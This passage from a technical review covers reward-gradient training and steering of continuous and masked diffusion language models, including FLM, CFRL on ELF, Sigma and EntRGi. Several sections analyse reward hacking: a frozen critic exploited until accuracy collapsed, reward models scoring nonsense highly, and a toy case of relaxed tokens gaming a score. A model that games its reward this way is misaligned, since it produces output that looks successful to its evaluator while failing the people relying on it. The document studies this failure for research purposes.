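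A pathwise gradient doesn't need that probability, but if the evaluator scores the decoded text, the gradient has to pass through the decoder. Suppose again that a vector is one number, and the encoder places "yes" at 1 and "no" at −1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. The decoder outputs "yes" for any value above 0. It decodes a noisy "yes" as "no" only about 0.04% of the time, so like CALM's decoder it is more than 99.9% accurate. But it outputs "yes" at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, so any score computed from the word is the same at all three. The score's derivative with respect to the vector is zero at practically every vector the model would produce, whether the evaluator is a verifier or a neural reward model.

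Relaxing the decoder's output to probabilities for "yes" and "no" helps little in this example. An ideal decoder is almost certain at z = 1, so the slope of its probability there is only about five billionths. CALM's real decoder may be less certain, but the training that makes it robust also pushes it toward certainty.

An evaluator that scored the vectors directly would avoid the decoder and supply a usable derivative. But many neighbouring vectors decode to the same four tokens, so the model would have a new way to cheat, by moving among them to raise its score without changing a word. And because CALM reads decoded tokens at each step, the derivative still could not pass from one chunk back to an earlier one. Shao and colleagues trained CALM to predict text, not to earn a reward, so these consequences of its design still need testing.

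### Flow maps from noise to text

In *Flow Map Language Models*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a passage of 1,024 tokens becomes a point with about 51 million coordinates. Generation starts from random noise at time 0 and reaches text at time 1. Along the way, a denoiser uses the noisy state to estimate the probability of each token at every position, and the sampler uses these probabilities to compute which way to move the state. At the end, the sampler picks the token with the largest coordinate at each position.

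This basic version, FLM (flow language model), needs many small steps. The researchers then train a flow map, which jumps from any time s to any later time t in one step, by requiring a long jump to agree with two shorter ones. They call the result FMLM. Its jump is a weighted average of the current state x and the output δ of a network:

X(x) = (1 − t)/(1 − s) · x + (t − s)/(1 − s) · δ(x)

For a jump all the way to the end, t is 1, so the first weight is 0, the second is 1, and the result is δ alone. Because δ comes from a softmax, each position holds a set of probabilities. These are "near one-hot", meaning that one token has almost all the probability, such as 0.98, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.02.

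A classifier's gradient can pass through a language model's output if that output is nearly one-hot. A classifier normally begins by looking up each token's embedding, which is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table. When the vector is only nearly one-hot, the same multiplication is differentiable and gives mostly one token's embedding with traces of others. This relaxation requires no Gumbel noise. However, the classifier was trained only on discrete tokens, so it is less reliable when the output is more mixed.

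### Steering text with a classifier

To steer generation, Lee and colleagues use Flow Map Reward Guidance, which Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How to Guide Your Flow*. Each step works as follows:

1. Jump from the current state to the end to get a preview of the finished text.
2. Score the preview with the classifier.
3. Backpropagate the score through the classifier and the jump to the current state.
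4. Take the next ordinary step and add the gradient, multiplied by a strength λ.

The model's parameters stay fixed. The pathwise gradient changes one passage while the model is writing it.

Huang and colleagues derive this rule from a trade-off between the final reward and the effort of pushing the state off its normal path. The exact solution depends on where the guided path will end, which nobody knows in advance, so they use the end of the unguided path instead. The error this causes shrinks with the square of λ. They warn that strong guidance encourages reward hacking and makes samples too similar. In a case they solve exactly, with normally distributed data of variance 1 and a quadratic reward, guidance with λ = 0.5 leaves 4% of the variance. The exact solution to the trade-off leaves 15%, and reweighting samples by their reward leaves 50%. Stopping the guidance early restores some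 variety.

They also show that, when realistic data lie on a smooth surface, passing the gradient back through an exact jump removes any part that points away from that surface. This could limit exploitation for images. Valid passages of text in one-hot form are isolated points rather than a smooth surface. The same argument therefore implies that an exact jump would remove the entire gradient, since small changes to the state would lead to the same passage. Steering text thus seems to depend on the learned jump being slightly blurred.

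Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* that an ideal denoiser's sensitivity to small changes in its input is proportional to its remaining uncertainty about a token, multiplied by a factor that grows sharply near the end of denoising. With a linear schedule, at time 0.9, this sensitivity is 45 by their measure when two tokens are equally likely, but about 0.18 when one token has 99.9% of the probability. If jumps to the end behave similarly, the reward's gradient mainly affects tokens the model is still uncertain about.

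### What the steering experiment found

Lee and colleagues steered models trained on web text towards a chosen topic, grammatical sentences, a chosen sentiment and inoffensive language. For each property, they trained a GPT-2 classifier to guide generation and used a separate BERT or RoBERTa classifier to score the results. They compared their models with two discrete diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly replacing masked tokens (MDLM) or random ones (Duo). The table gives the probability that the scoring classifier assigned to the desired property.

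| Steps and model | Topic | Grammaticality | Sentiment | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 steps: FLM | 0.921 | 0.240 | 0.940 | 0.930 |
| 1,024 steps: MDLM | 0.703 | 0.255 | 0.614 | 0.835 |
| 1,024 steps: Duo | 0.840 | 0.202 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| 8 steps: FMLM | 0.840 | 0.131 | 0.948 | 0.903 |
| 8 steps: MDLM, few-step version | 0.793 | 0.109 | 0.477 | 0.845 |
| 8 steps: Duo, few-step version | 0.622 | 0.099 | 0.506 | 0.850 |

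The flow models scored highest except on grammaticality at 1,024 steps, where MDLM was slightly ahead. The eight-step results are a more direct test of the flow map, because the 1,024-step runs use the model as it was before the researchers trained it to jump. With only two steps, FMLM scored 0.775 on sentiment, compared with at most 0.384 for the other models.

The comparison has no unsteered scores, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the steering. For example, all the models score above 0.8 on safety, perhaps because most web text is inoffensive. Fluency does have an unsteered figure, measured by how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text (lower is better). At 1,024 steps, FLM's figure was 62.2 without steering and 84.0 when steered towards a sentiment. At four steps, FMLM's figure was 111.3 without steering and between 110.0 and 117.8 with it, so steering had little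 effect on its fluency.

A separate classifier gave the steered text a sentiment score of 0.948, so the steering did more than exploit flaws in the GPT-2 guide. But the guide and the scorer were trained on the same kind of labelled examples and may share weaknesses, such as relying on a few emotional words. The main results also omit the guide's own scores, so readers can't tell whether they rose more than the scorer's. The models have 179 million parameters, and their grammar is limited. Even when the researchers steered them towards grammatical text, the scorer gave the output a low probability of being acceptable.

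### Training a flow map on a reward

Steering has to be repeated for every passage. *WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) presents Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps, a method for training a flow map's parameters on a reward.

Backpropagating the reward through the jump from noise to the finished sample is the obvious approach, but it failed in a way the researchers call reward hacking. Training increased the reward from the long jump, but the model's small-step motion did not learn to follow the same path. The problem was this mismatch between two parts of the generator, not a mistake by the evaluator.

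Mammadov and colleagues instead use a frozen copy of the model to jump from noise to an intermediate state, and then to a finished sample. They score the sample, subtract a penalty for departing from the original model's path, and differentiate the result with respect to the intermediate state. They then train the model to move from that state in its original direction plus this gradient. A further loss keeps the long jumps consistent with the small steps. For their large image experiments, they simplified the method by using the reward's gradient at the finished image without passing it back through the jump, which improved both reward and variety.

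They trained a text-to-image model on HPSv2, one of the human-preference scores that Clark and colleagues used for DRaFT. The score rose from 0.274 to 0.398 with 50 sampling steps, compared with 0.303 for Flow-GRPO, a score-function method. The new method reached Flow-GRPO's best score with 280 times less computation. PickScore, which was not used in training, also rose more than with Flow-GRPO, so some of the gain carried over to another evaluator. But variety fell more than with Flow-GRPO, dropping from 0.281 to 0.217 on one measure, compared with 0.250 for Flow-GRPO. On ImageNet, the same measure fell from 0.841 to 0.460.

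These experiments cover images and a one-dimensional example, not text. Lee and colleagues only steer models that are already trained, though they suggest that flow maps would suit reinforcement learning for language. CFRL trains a flow language model on a reward but relies on a critic.

Applying the method to text could cause a problem that images don't have. The usual objective in reward training makes high-reward samples more likely without creating new kinds of sample, so the outputs are still text. The Wasserstein objective moves each sample to the point with the best balance of reward and distance moved. A realistic image has many other realistic images near it, but the best point near a one-hot passage may lie between tokens, where it corresponds to no text and the evaluator's score means little. Converting each vector back to a token by picking its largest coordinate would then either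 restore the original token or replace it with another.

### How capable continuous diffusion models had become

In October 2026, a group led by NVIDIA released Nemotron-Labs-Sigma in versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* as the first large-scale family of its kind. Sigma represents each token with 16 numbers and generates text in blocks of 32 tokens. It starts each block from noise, refines it, and then picks definite tokens, which it uses as input when generating the next block.

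The table compares the 8B model, before instruction training, with similar-sized models. The average covers six math and coding benchmarks.

| Model | Type | Average (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma 8B, 256 steps per block | Continuous diffusion | 71.2 | 88.6 | 65.1 |
| Sigma 8B, 32 steps per block | Continuous diffusion | 70.2 | 88.5 | 65.4 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B | Masked diffusion | 70.2 | 87.3 | 62.8 |
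| Sigma's starting model | Autoregressive | 69.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Autoregressive | 68.9 | 86.7 | 64.6 |
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 41.8 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

Sigma is clearly competitive at this size, but its lead of about one point is weak evidence that continuous diffusion is better. Yang and colleagues tuned the sampler on some of the same benchmarks, and the best result needs eight network runs per token, compared with one for an ordinary model. Much of Sigma's ability also comes from an autoregressive model, which the researchers trained on more than 300 billion additional tokens. After instruction training, the 3B version averaged 53.3% on ten benchmarks. The comparable masked diffusion model averaged 52.9%, or 55.5% when it wrote one token at a time like an ordinary language model.

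One-hot flows like FLM do much worse on reasoning. Davis and colleagues trained several kinds of model to solve grade-school math problems by writing short Python programs. The one-hot flow solved 4.4% of the problems, and almost half of its programs referred to variables that didn't exist. Discrete diffusion solved 33.7%. Making the flow's training more like generation raised its accuracy to 16.0%, and adding SemiCat, which reveals some exact tokens while the rest are still noisy, raised it to 32.9%. Longer training and a better sampler brought SemiCat to 49.9%, although the discrete models didn't get the same improvements.

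SemiCat gained accuracy by bringing back discrete tokens during generation, and CALM and Sigma also take discrete tokens as input at each generation step. This limits how far back a reward's derivative could pass. In Sigma, it could pass through the denoising steps of one block, but a 320-token solution has ten blocks, and the derivative would stop wherever the model picked tokens as input for the next block.

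## A flow language model trained through a critic

Unlike Sigma, ELF (Embedded Language Flows) refines a whole response as vectors and picks tokens only once, at the end. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained ELF on reasoning problems with a pathwise gradient. Their method, CFRL, is probably the most direct test so far of such a gradient on text. A critic learns to predict the verifier's output from unfinished responses, and CFRL differentiates that prediction rather than the verifier itself.

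### How ELF turns noise into text

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, get a vector for each token from T5, a pretrained text encoder. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in different sentences. In training, they mix these clean vectors x with random noise ε,

z = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

and the network learns to estimate x from z. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 0. At each step, the network produces an estimate x̂ of the clean vectors, and the sampler moves z toward it at a speed of (x̂ − z)/(1 − t). If one coordinate of z is 0.2 at t = 0.5 and the network's estimate is 0.9, the speed is 1.4, and a step of 0.1 takes the coordinate to 0.34.

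When t reaches 1, the same network runs once more in a decoding mode. A matrix turns its output into a score for every vocabulary token, and the model picks the highest-scoring token at each position. FLM's training compares predicted tokens with real ones all along the path from noise to text, while ELF's training compares them only at this last step. Hu and colleagues report that a 105-million-parameter ELF model produced more fluent text than FLM, MDLM and Duo, by the measure used in the FLM experiments. It used fewer steps and a tenth of the training tokens.

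Two features of the sampler matter for reward training. Self-conditioning gives the network its previous estimate x̂ as an extra input at every step. The sampler can also mix fresh noise into z at every step, so that one prompt leads to many different responses. Han and colleagues mainly used a 64-step sampler with so much fresh noise that z carries little information from one step to the next. By their formulas, the new z at step 24 weights the latest estimate by only about 0.04 and fresh noise by 0.875. Most of what the model has computed by then must therefore pass to later steps through self-conditioning.

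### Stochastic value gradients

CFRL's gradient comes from robot control. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, wanted to train a controller by backpropagation even when its actions and its surroundings were partly random. They wrote both as functions of independent noise, the form a pathwise gradient requires:

a = π(s, η; θ)

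s′ = f(s, a, ξ)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and η and ξ are the noise. A learned value function V predicts the reward still to come from the next state. Leaving out the factor that discounts later rewards, the gradient for one step is

(∂r/∂a + ∂V/∂s′ · ∂f/∂a) · ∂π/∂θ

where r is the immediate reward. One can also backpropagate through the whole trajectory, but f is usually a learned model of the surroundings, and the errors in its derivatives multiply from step to step. With a value function, the derivative has to pass through only one step. Heess and colleagues called this version SVG(1) and used it to train simulated swimming snakes, robot arms and a running cheetah. They kept retraining the value function as the controller changed.

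Text generation with ELF is simpler. The sampler's formula serves as f, so f doesn't have to be learned. No reward arrives before the end, so ∂r/∂a disappears and only the derivative of V remains. V, the value of an unfinished response, is the probability that the finished one will pass the verifier.

This probability can have a useful slope even though the verdict has none. In the earlier example, where x = θ + ε and the reward is 1 if x exceeds 3, the probability of that reward is a smooth function of θ. At θ = 2, it is about 0.16 and its slope is about 0.24. A critic that has learned this function from many rewards of 0 and 1 supplies the slope without anyone differentiating the jump. In ELF, the noise from later steps smooths the verdict in the same way. No noise remains after the last step, so the value is again flat with jumps, which is why CFRL's critic scores intermediate states.

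### One round of CFRL

The critic is a copy of the ELF network with a small extra network, the head, that outputs the predicted chance of success. It takes both the noisy vectors z and the latest estimate x̂. Before reward training, Han and colleagues train it on between 16,000 and 64,000 responses, depending on the task, and label each intermediate state with the verdict on the finished response. After that, one round goes as follows:

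1. Choose a random step from the middle of generation, between 8 and 40 of 64, and run the sampler up to it without storing gradients.
2. Run the denoising network once with gradients, form the next state and compute the critic's prediction.
3. Backpropagate the prediction through the critic and that one network call, and change the model's parameters to raise it.
4. Generate fresh responses to the end, decode them, run the verifier on the text, and retrain the critic's head on the results.

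The verifier appears only in the fourth step, where it returns a 0 or a 1. In the third step, the derivative reaches the model by two routes,

(w · ∂V/∂z + ∂V/∂x̂) · dx̂/dθ

where w is the weight of the new estimate in z. The first term covers the effect on the noisy vectors, and the second covers the effect through self-conditioning. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of sampling steps, because the derivative passes through only one of them.

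Han and colleagues built two versions of the critic. The pooled critic averages the features of all token positions and applies the head once, which gives one value per state. The per-position critic applies the head at every position and combines the results. It also learns to predict the verdict on the whole response from each position separately.

A third variant uses a score-function gradient with group-relative advantages instead of a critic, as GRPO does. It computes its log-probabilities from the sampler's Gaussian noise, as DDPO does for images.

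### Results on four tasks

In Countdown, the model must use a sequence of arithmetic steps to turn four or five given numbers into a target. Game24 is the same task with four numbers and a target of 24. In Knights and Knaves, each character always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which characters are liars. The fourth task is Sudoku. Exact programs check all the answers. Han and colleagues first fine-tuned ELF on worked examples of each task, then applied the three variants. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, which is slightly larger than ELF, in the same way, then applied ordinary GRPO.

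| Accuracy (%) | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, fine-tuned | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
| ELF + score-function gradient | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| ELF + pooled critic | 47.4 | 64.1 | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| ELF + per-position critic | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 45.1 | 0.8 | 92.7 | 28.0 |
| GPT-2 + GRPO | 60.9 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 46.7 |

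The per-position critic gave the best ELF model on every task. Its 14-point gain on Game24 is far too large to be due to chance, although the roughly 800 test problems are reorderings of only 269 sets of numbers. On Sudoku, its lead of less than a point over the score-function variant on 1,000 puzzles is well within the noise, and the pooled critic hardly improved on the starting model.

The score-function variant improved when Han and colleagues took two update steps per batch and added GRPO's clipping rule. It reached 50.0% on Game24 in one table and 51.1% in another, about the same as the pooled critic. On that task, only the per-position critic clearly beats a reasonably tuned score-function method.

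The critic-based runs also used three to five times as much computation to generate responses on most tasks, partly because the score-function variant trained with only 16 sampling steps. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the difference in results. With 64 steps, the same score-function recipe would use about as much computation as the critic-based runs, and it gained only 3.5 points on Game24 and 0.1 on Countdown.

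Ordinary GRPO raised GPT-2's accuracy by 15.8 points on Countdown and 18.7 on Game24, larger gains than any variant of CFRL achieved with ELF. These results are a clear exception to Han and colleagues' suggestion that score-function methods can add only a few points. The pathwise gradient seems to have given a continuous model some of the benefit that a token model already gets from GRPO.

A further caveat to the gain on Knights and Knaves is that Han and colleagues deliberately started from an early checkpoint, after four passes through the training data. After eight passes, supervised training alone reached 99.7%, compared with 77.5% for the best reward-trained model.

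The verifier was also used in a simpler way: the model answers new problems, the verifier selects the correct answers, and supervised training continues on those. On Knights and Knaves, five rounds of this took the reward-trained model to 99.1% and the fine-tuned model without reward training to 99.6%. On Countdown, the reward-trained model fell to 45.5% after four rounds, slightly below the 46.4% of the model that had skipped reward training. It recovered to 51.4% only when the critic also guided how the model generated answers in the last two rounds.

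### Testing whether the gradients agree

To compare the gradients themselves, Han and colleagues used the fine-tuned Game24 model from before reward training. They generated up to 2,048 responses and computed a gradient for each at step 24. They randomly split the responses into two halves, averaged the gradients in each, and measured the cosine between the averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. If the gradient contains a signal, the cosine should rise with the number of responses. As a control, they gave every response the same advantage, which makes the true average gradient zero.

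| Gradient | 256 responses | 1,024 responses | 2,048 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, score-function | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| ELF, zero-mean control | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| ELF, pathwise with per-position critic | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2, score-function | near 0 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

ELF's score-function gradient was indistinguishable from the control even with 2,048 responses, while 256 were enough for the pathwise gradients to agree well. Han and colleagues attribute this to the number of random choices that share a single advantage. A Game24 response has 56 positions with 512 numbers each, and the sampler adds noise to all of them at 63 steps, which makes about 1.8 million random numbers. The score-function gradient multiplies each one by the same advantage, whether or not it affected the answer. In GPT-2, the random choices are the tokens, and a response has only a few dozen.

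The score-function variant nevertheless gained more than three points on three of the four tasks. It trained on about 77,000 responses per task, so a signal too weak to detect in 2,048 responses could still have accumulated.

Agreement doesn't show that a gradient is correct, because a consistently wrong critic also gives consistent gradients. Özeren and Assenmacher's linear critic, for example, had the same slope at every latent thought and still didn't improve accuracy. Han and colleagues therefore also made a single update along each gradient, averaged over 1,024 responses, and then measured accuracy. They expressed the length of the update as a fraction of the distance the parameters move in a full training run.

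On Game24, an update of half that distance along the pathwise gradient raised accuracy by 4.4 points (95% interval 2.2 to 6.6). The score-function gradient raised it by 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero, and a random direction raised it by 0.2. At the full distance, the pathwise update lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so the critic's slope is reliable only near the starting model.

These updates used the optimizer AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately. Without this rescaling, more than 90% of the gradient's squared length lay in 1% of the parameters, and a pathwise update half as long reduced accuracy from 43% to zero. A score-function update of that same length lowered accuracy by only about two points. The pathwise gradient usually helps, but when the step is badly scaled it can evidently do much more damage than the noisy score-function gradient.

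Both tests show that the pathwise gradient was more useful here, but they don't show that its lower variance is the reason. The critic had already learned from 16,000 verified responses before the comparison, while the score-function gradient had only the responses in the test. The score-function gradient also treats the stored estimates x̂ as fixed, so unlike the pathwise gradient, it misses any effect that a parameter change has through self-conditioning. With this sampler, self-conditioning carries most of the information, and the remaining route has a weight of about 0.04 at the tested step. A fairer comparison would include the self-conditioning route in the score-function gradient, or use a model without self-conditioning.

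### When the critic stopped learning

The most important result for evaluator exploitation comes from a run in which Han and colleagues skipped the fourth step and kept the critic's head fixed while the model trained. The critic was as accurate at the start as in the main Game24 run, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the verifier's verdicts.

Accuracy on the held-out problems rose from 44.0% to 49.3%, then collapsed to 0.5% by the end of the run. Meanwhile, the critic's prediction for the training problems rose from about 3 after 250 updates to more than 80 after 1,500. These values are log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of success, 3 means about 95%, and 80 is practically certainty. Over the same period, the model's real success rate on those problems fell from 78% to 0%. When the researchers retrained the head after every update, the run peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%.

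Training exploited the critic rather than the verifier. If the model had learned to fool the verifier, its measured success rate would have risen, but by the end the verifier rejected almost everything the model wrote. The two runs started with the same critic and differed only in the retraining, so it is reasonable to credit the retraining with preventing the collapse. Giving a frozen critic more initial training data didn't prevent it.

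The critic's high correlation with the verdict evidently gave little protection. Initial training teaches the critic to predict outcomes for responses the model already writes, but the gradient also depends on the critic's slope, and updates soon take the model to states the critic has never scored. One measurement suggests how errors could arise even near familiar states. When the researchers changed one token of a successful Game24 response to make the answer wrong, the per-position critic's value fell by only about 2 on the log-odds scale. A prediction of 95% would fall to about 72%, while the true chance of passing falls to zero.

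The objective may have made the collapse more extreme. The main recipe raises the log-odds of success, not the probability. In Han and colleagues' ablations with a retrained critic, using the probability instead lowered the best accuracy by 4.0 points and the final accuracy by 6.1. But log-odds have no upper limit, so their gradient remains even when the predicted probability is almost 1, while the probability's own gradient would fade. The paper doesn't report a frozen-critic run that uses the probability, so it is unclear how much this would have slowed the collapse.

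### What retraining the critic can and can't repair

Retraining the critic runs the model's latest responses through the decoder and the verifier. If the updates have led the model to states that the critic wrongly scores highly, the decoded answers fail and the critic learns to score those states lower. Su and colleagues' CoRe gets this correction from real videos, while CFRL gets it from an exact check of each finished answer, which is a stronger source when such a check exists.

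The retraining doesn't have to be very thorough. It changes only the head, and each round adds 32 new states to a store of 16,384, so the head learns from states collected over the last 512 rounds. Every ten rounds, Han and colleagues test how well the critic separates successes from failures among the newest 256 states. If it ranks a random success above a random failure less than 90% of the time, they train it further before continuing with the model. The model learns slowly, which gives the critic time to catch up.

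However, retraining alone isn't enough. The table shows the Game24 results for different critics. In the last three rows, the researchers changed how they built or prepared the critic, and apparently still retrained the head as usual.

| Critic | Correlation with the verdict at the start | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.93 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Head not retrained | 0.93 | 49.3 | 0.5 |
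| Whole critic retrained, not only the head | 0.93 | 49.7 | 49.3 |
| No estimate x̂ in its input | 0.53 | 47.0 | 12.9 |
| Copied network not fine-tuned beforehand | 0.65 | 51.7 | 13.4 |
| Random starting parameters | 0.43 | 37.9 | 4.1 |

All three less accurate critics led to a collapse. Han and colleagues don't report the critics' predicted values over time, so we can't be sure that exploitation was the cause, but a critic that misjudges many states would give the optimizer more errors to exploit. Preventing exploitation seems to require a good critic at the start and continual correction afterwards. This would also fit the instability that Özeren and Assenmacher saw when they retrained their linear critic. Retraining the whole critic prevented the collapse but scored almost nine points lower than retraining only the head, perhaps because it changed the objective too much between updates.

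A more basic limit is that retraining can only make the critic's scores match the verifier's results. Suppose the Game24 verifier had a bug and accepted answers that used a number twice. The critic couldn't learn that such answers earn a reward until the model wrote one, although the critic's gradient might lead there by accident. Once a few such answers had passed, retraining would teach the critic to score their intermediate states highly, and its gradient would push other responses toward the same mistake. CFRL's verifiers check the arithmetic, the numbers used and the final result exactly, so this possibility remains untested. The same problem would arise if a flawed reward model replaced the verifier.

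### Why one value per position worked better

There is only weak evidence that locating errors makes the per-position critic work better. In incorrect Sudoku grids, its readings ranked a correct cell above a wrong one only 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each position learns to predict the verdict on the whole response, so the readings mostly reflect the response as a whole.

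The two critics were also nearly equivalent when Han and colleagues tested them on the same model. They predicted the verdict equally well, and the cosine between their gradients was 0.83 to 0.90. A difference appeared only as training continued. When the researchers swapped the critics after 250 updates, the model given the per-position critic climbed to the higher level, and the model given the pooled critic fell to the lower one.

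One possible reason is that the pooled critic's gradient pushes the features at every position in the same direction, because the head receives only their average, while the per-position critic can push each position differently. On Countdown, the pooled critic also became worse at separating successes from failures as the model changed, and the model's accuracy declined. On Sudoku, though, accuracy declined under both critics even while they still separated successes from failures well, so the check on the critic doesn't catch every problem.

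The gains also depended on the sampler. Training with the low-compute sampler and testing with the 64-step one reduced the gain on Game24 by 9.4 points, or about two-thirds. A critic predicts the chance of success under a particular sampler, so a change that helps with one sampler may not help with another.

### Other attempts to use reward gradients on continuous text

Han and colleagues say they are the first to reliably improve a continuous language model's reasoning through pathwise reinforcement learning. They tested one small model on four synthetic tasks with exact verifiers, and they note that larger models, natural-language tasks and learned rewards remain untested. No independent group seems to have replicated the result.

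The closest evidence on learned rewards comes from *TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which turns Mistral 7B into a diffusion model that refines scores for every vocabulary token. A reward model trained on human preferences steers generation, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. At each step, the method converts the scores into probabilities, feeds the corresponding mixture of token embeddings to the reward model, and moves the scores along the reward's gradient. Light guidance improved the answers slightly, but strong guidance produced nonsense, mostly dashes, that the reward model still scored highly. Unlike CFRL's critic, this reward model was not updated, and no verifier was available to correct it. The mixtures of embeddings also differed from its training data, as they did for the classifier that steered FLM.

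Instability is a problem outside text too. In *Reparameterization Flow Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) train flow models that output robot movements, backpropagating the reward through both the flow and a differentiable simulation. The straightforward version often became unstable. They add two terms to the objective, one for stability and one for exploration, and report good results on walking and object-handling tasks. The simulation supplies the derivative that a text verifier lacks, so these experiments don't need a critic to provide it.

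ELF itself may also be unusually fragile. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) guides ELF and FLM with a separate probe, then tries to train the probe's effect into each model. FLM learned the effect in very few training steps, but ELF tended to collapse. The paper lists the T5 vectors, self-conditioning and the noisy sampler among the possible causes, and CFRL uses all three. Some of CFRL's instability could therefore come from ELF rather than from reward gradients in general.

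Other recent work on continuous language flows doesn't settle this, because it improves the models without a reward. *DeltaFlow* (2026) replaces much of ELF's attention mechanism with an alternative that needs less compute, and *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) changes the supervised loss of a related model. Testing CFRL on FLM would be informative, since FLM has held up better under similar training. If a frozen critic led to the same collapse there, ELF's peculiarities would be a less likely explanation.

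## Masked diffusion language models and relaxed tokens

Masked diffusion language models refine a whole response over several steps, as ELF does, but their intermediate states are discrete tokens. To get a reward gradient into such a model, researchers either relax the tokens into mixtures of embeddings or keep them discrete and approximate the gradient with the straight-through estimator.

A response starts as a row of mask tokens. At each step, the network computes, in one pass, a probability for every vocabulary token at every masked position. The sampler picks a few positions, often those with the most certain predictions, and draws a token for each. In the language models discussed here, a token never changes once drawn. Generation ends when no masks remain.

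Drawing a token blocks the gradient, as in an ordinary language model, but the network also outputs probabilities for every masked position. Together with the tokens already drawn, these probabilities give a rough preview of the finished response, which a reward model can score. The gradient of that score can shift the probabilities before the sampler draws the next tokens.

### Mixtures and straight-through gradients

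Suppose the network gives token k the probability q_k at some masked position, and the reward model's embedding for that token is E_k. The reward model can then receive one of two inputs:

soft embedding = Σ q_k · E_k

hard embedding = E_j, where token j is a random draw from q

The soft embedding is a relaxation, but the reward model, like the classifier that steered FLM, was trained only on real tokens. When the network spreads its probability over many tokens, the soft embedding averages their embeddings and can lie far from all of them, where training did not constrain the reward model's score or gradient.

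The straight-through estimator gives the reward model the hard embedding of the drawn token, so the score is reliable, but it applies the gradient computed at that embedding to the mixture of token embeddings. The hard embedding and the mixture tend to be further apart when the network is more uncertain, so the mismatch is worst at the start of denoising, when nearly all tokens are masked.

*Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Rout, Lugmayr and colleagues, 2026) develops anchored posterior sampling (APS), mainly for restoring and editing images. APS uses the straight-through estimator. It also changes the order of generation by first fixing the tokens that have high probability after steering.

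The paper's only language experiment used a small reward model to steer Dream 7B, a masked diffusion model. The score from a separate judge model rose 22%, from 3.75 to 4.58. The test had only 20 questions, and the reward model and judge are both Qwen3 models, so they may share preferences.

### A score that exists only between two tokens

A small example shows how a relaxation can mislead training. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the reward model computes

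r(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x + 6.4x(1 − x)

The two tokens score 0.2 and 0.6, so sampled text can score at most 0.6. The last term is zero at both tokens, so training on real tokens would never reveal it, even though it dominates the score between them.

A relaxed policy that gives the better token probability p feeds x = p into the reward model. The slope of the score is 6.8 − 12.8x, which is positive below x = 0.531 and negative above it, so training moves p to that value, where the score is 2.006. Tokens sampled from the resulting policy score 0.41 on average. If the policy had started at p = 0.9, training would have raised the measured score from 1.14 to 2.006 while lowering the average score of its sampled tokens from 0.56 to 0.41.

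The score-function gradient doesn't have this problem because it uses only the scores of sampled tokens. Their average is 0.2 + 0.4p, which rises with p all the way to p = 1.

The straight-through estimator does no better than the relaxation here. The reward model reads only real tokens and returns only 0.2 or 0.6, so its scores look normal, but its slope is 6.8 at the worse token and −6.0 at the better one. The probability-weighted average of these slopes is 6.8 − 12.8p, which is zero at p = 0.531, as with the relaxation. The exact match depends on the reward being quadratic, but in general the slope at a token depends on how the score changes around it, where there are no real tokens to train on.

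Gumbel-softmax can avoid the trap if the temperature is low enough, because most of its mixtures then lie close to one of the tokens. At a temperature of 0.1, the best policy in this example has p at about 0.82, and its sampled tokens average 0.53. Below about 0.06, the best policy always picks the better token, but lowering the temperature also makes the gradient noisier.

### How EntRGi combines the two inputs

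EntRGi (Entropy-aware Reward Guidance) mixes the soft and hard embeddings in proportions that depend on the network's uncertainty. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, give the reward model this input at each masked position:

input = (1 − w) · soft embedding + w · hard embedding

w = H(q) / log K

H(q) is the entropy of the token probabilities, and K is the size of the vocabulary. The weight w is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all tokens are equally likely. The backward pass goes only through the soft embedding. Fixing w at 0 gives the plain mixture, and fixing it at 1 gives the straight-through method of APS.

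At each denoising step, EntRGi builds this input, scores the whole preview, backpropagates the score to the logits and moves them along the gradient. It usually does this three times before the sampler draws the next token. The language model's parameters stay fixed.

Tejaswi and colleagues argue that a soft embedding does little harm when entropy is low, because it is then close to a real token. When entropy is high, a hard token keeps the preview readable. This matters because the gradient at one position depends on how the reward model processes all the others.

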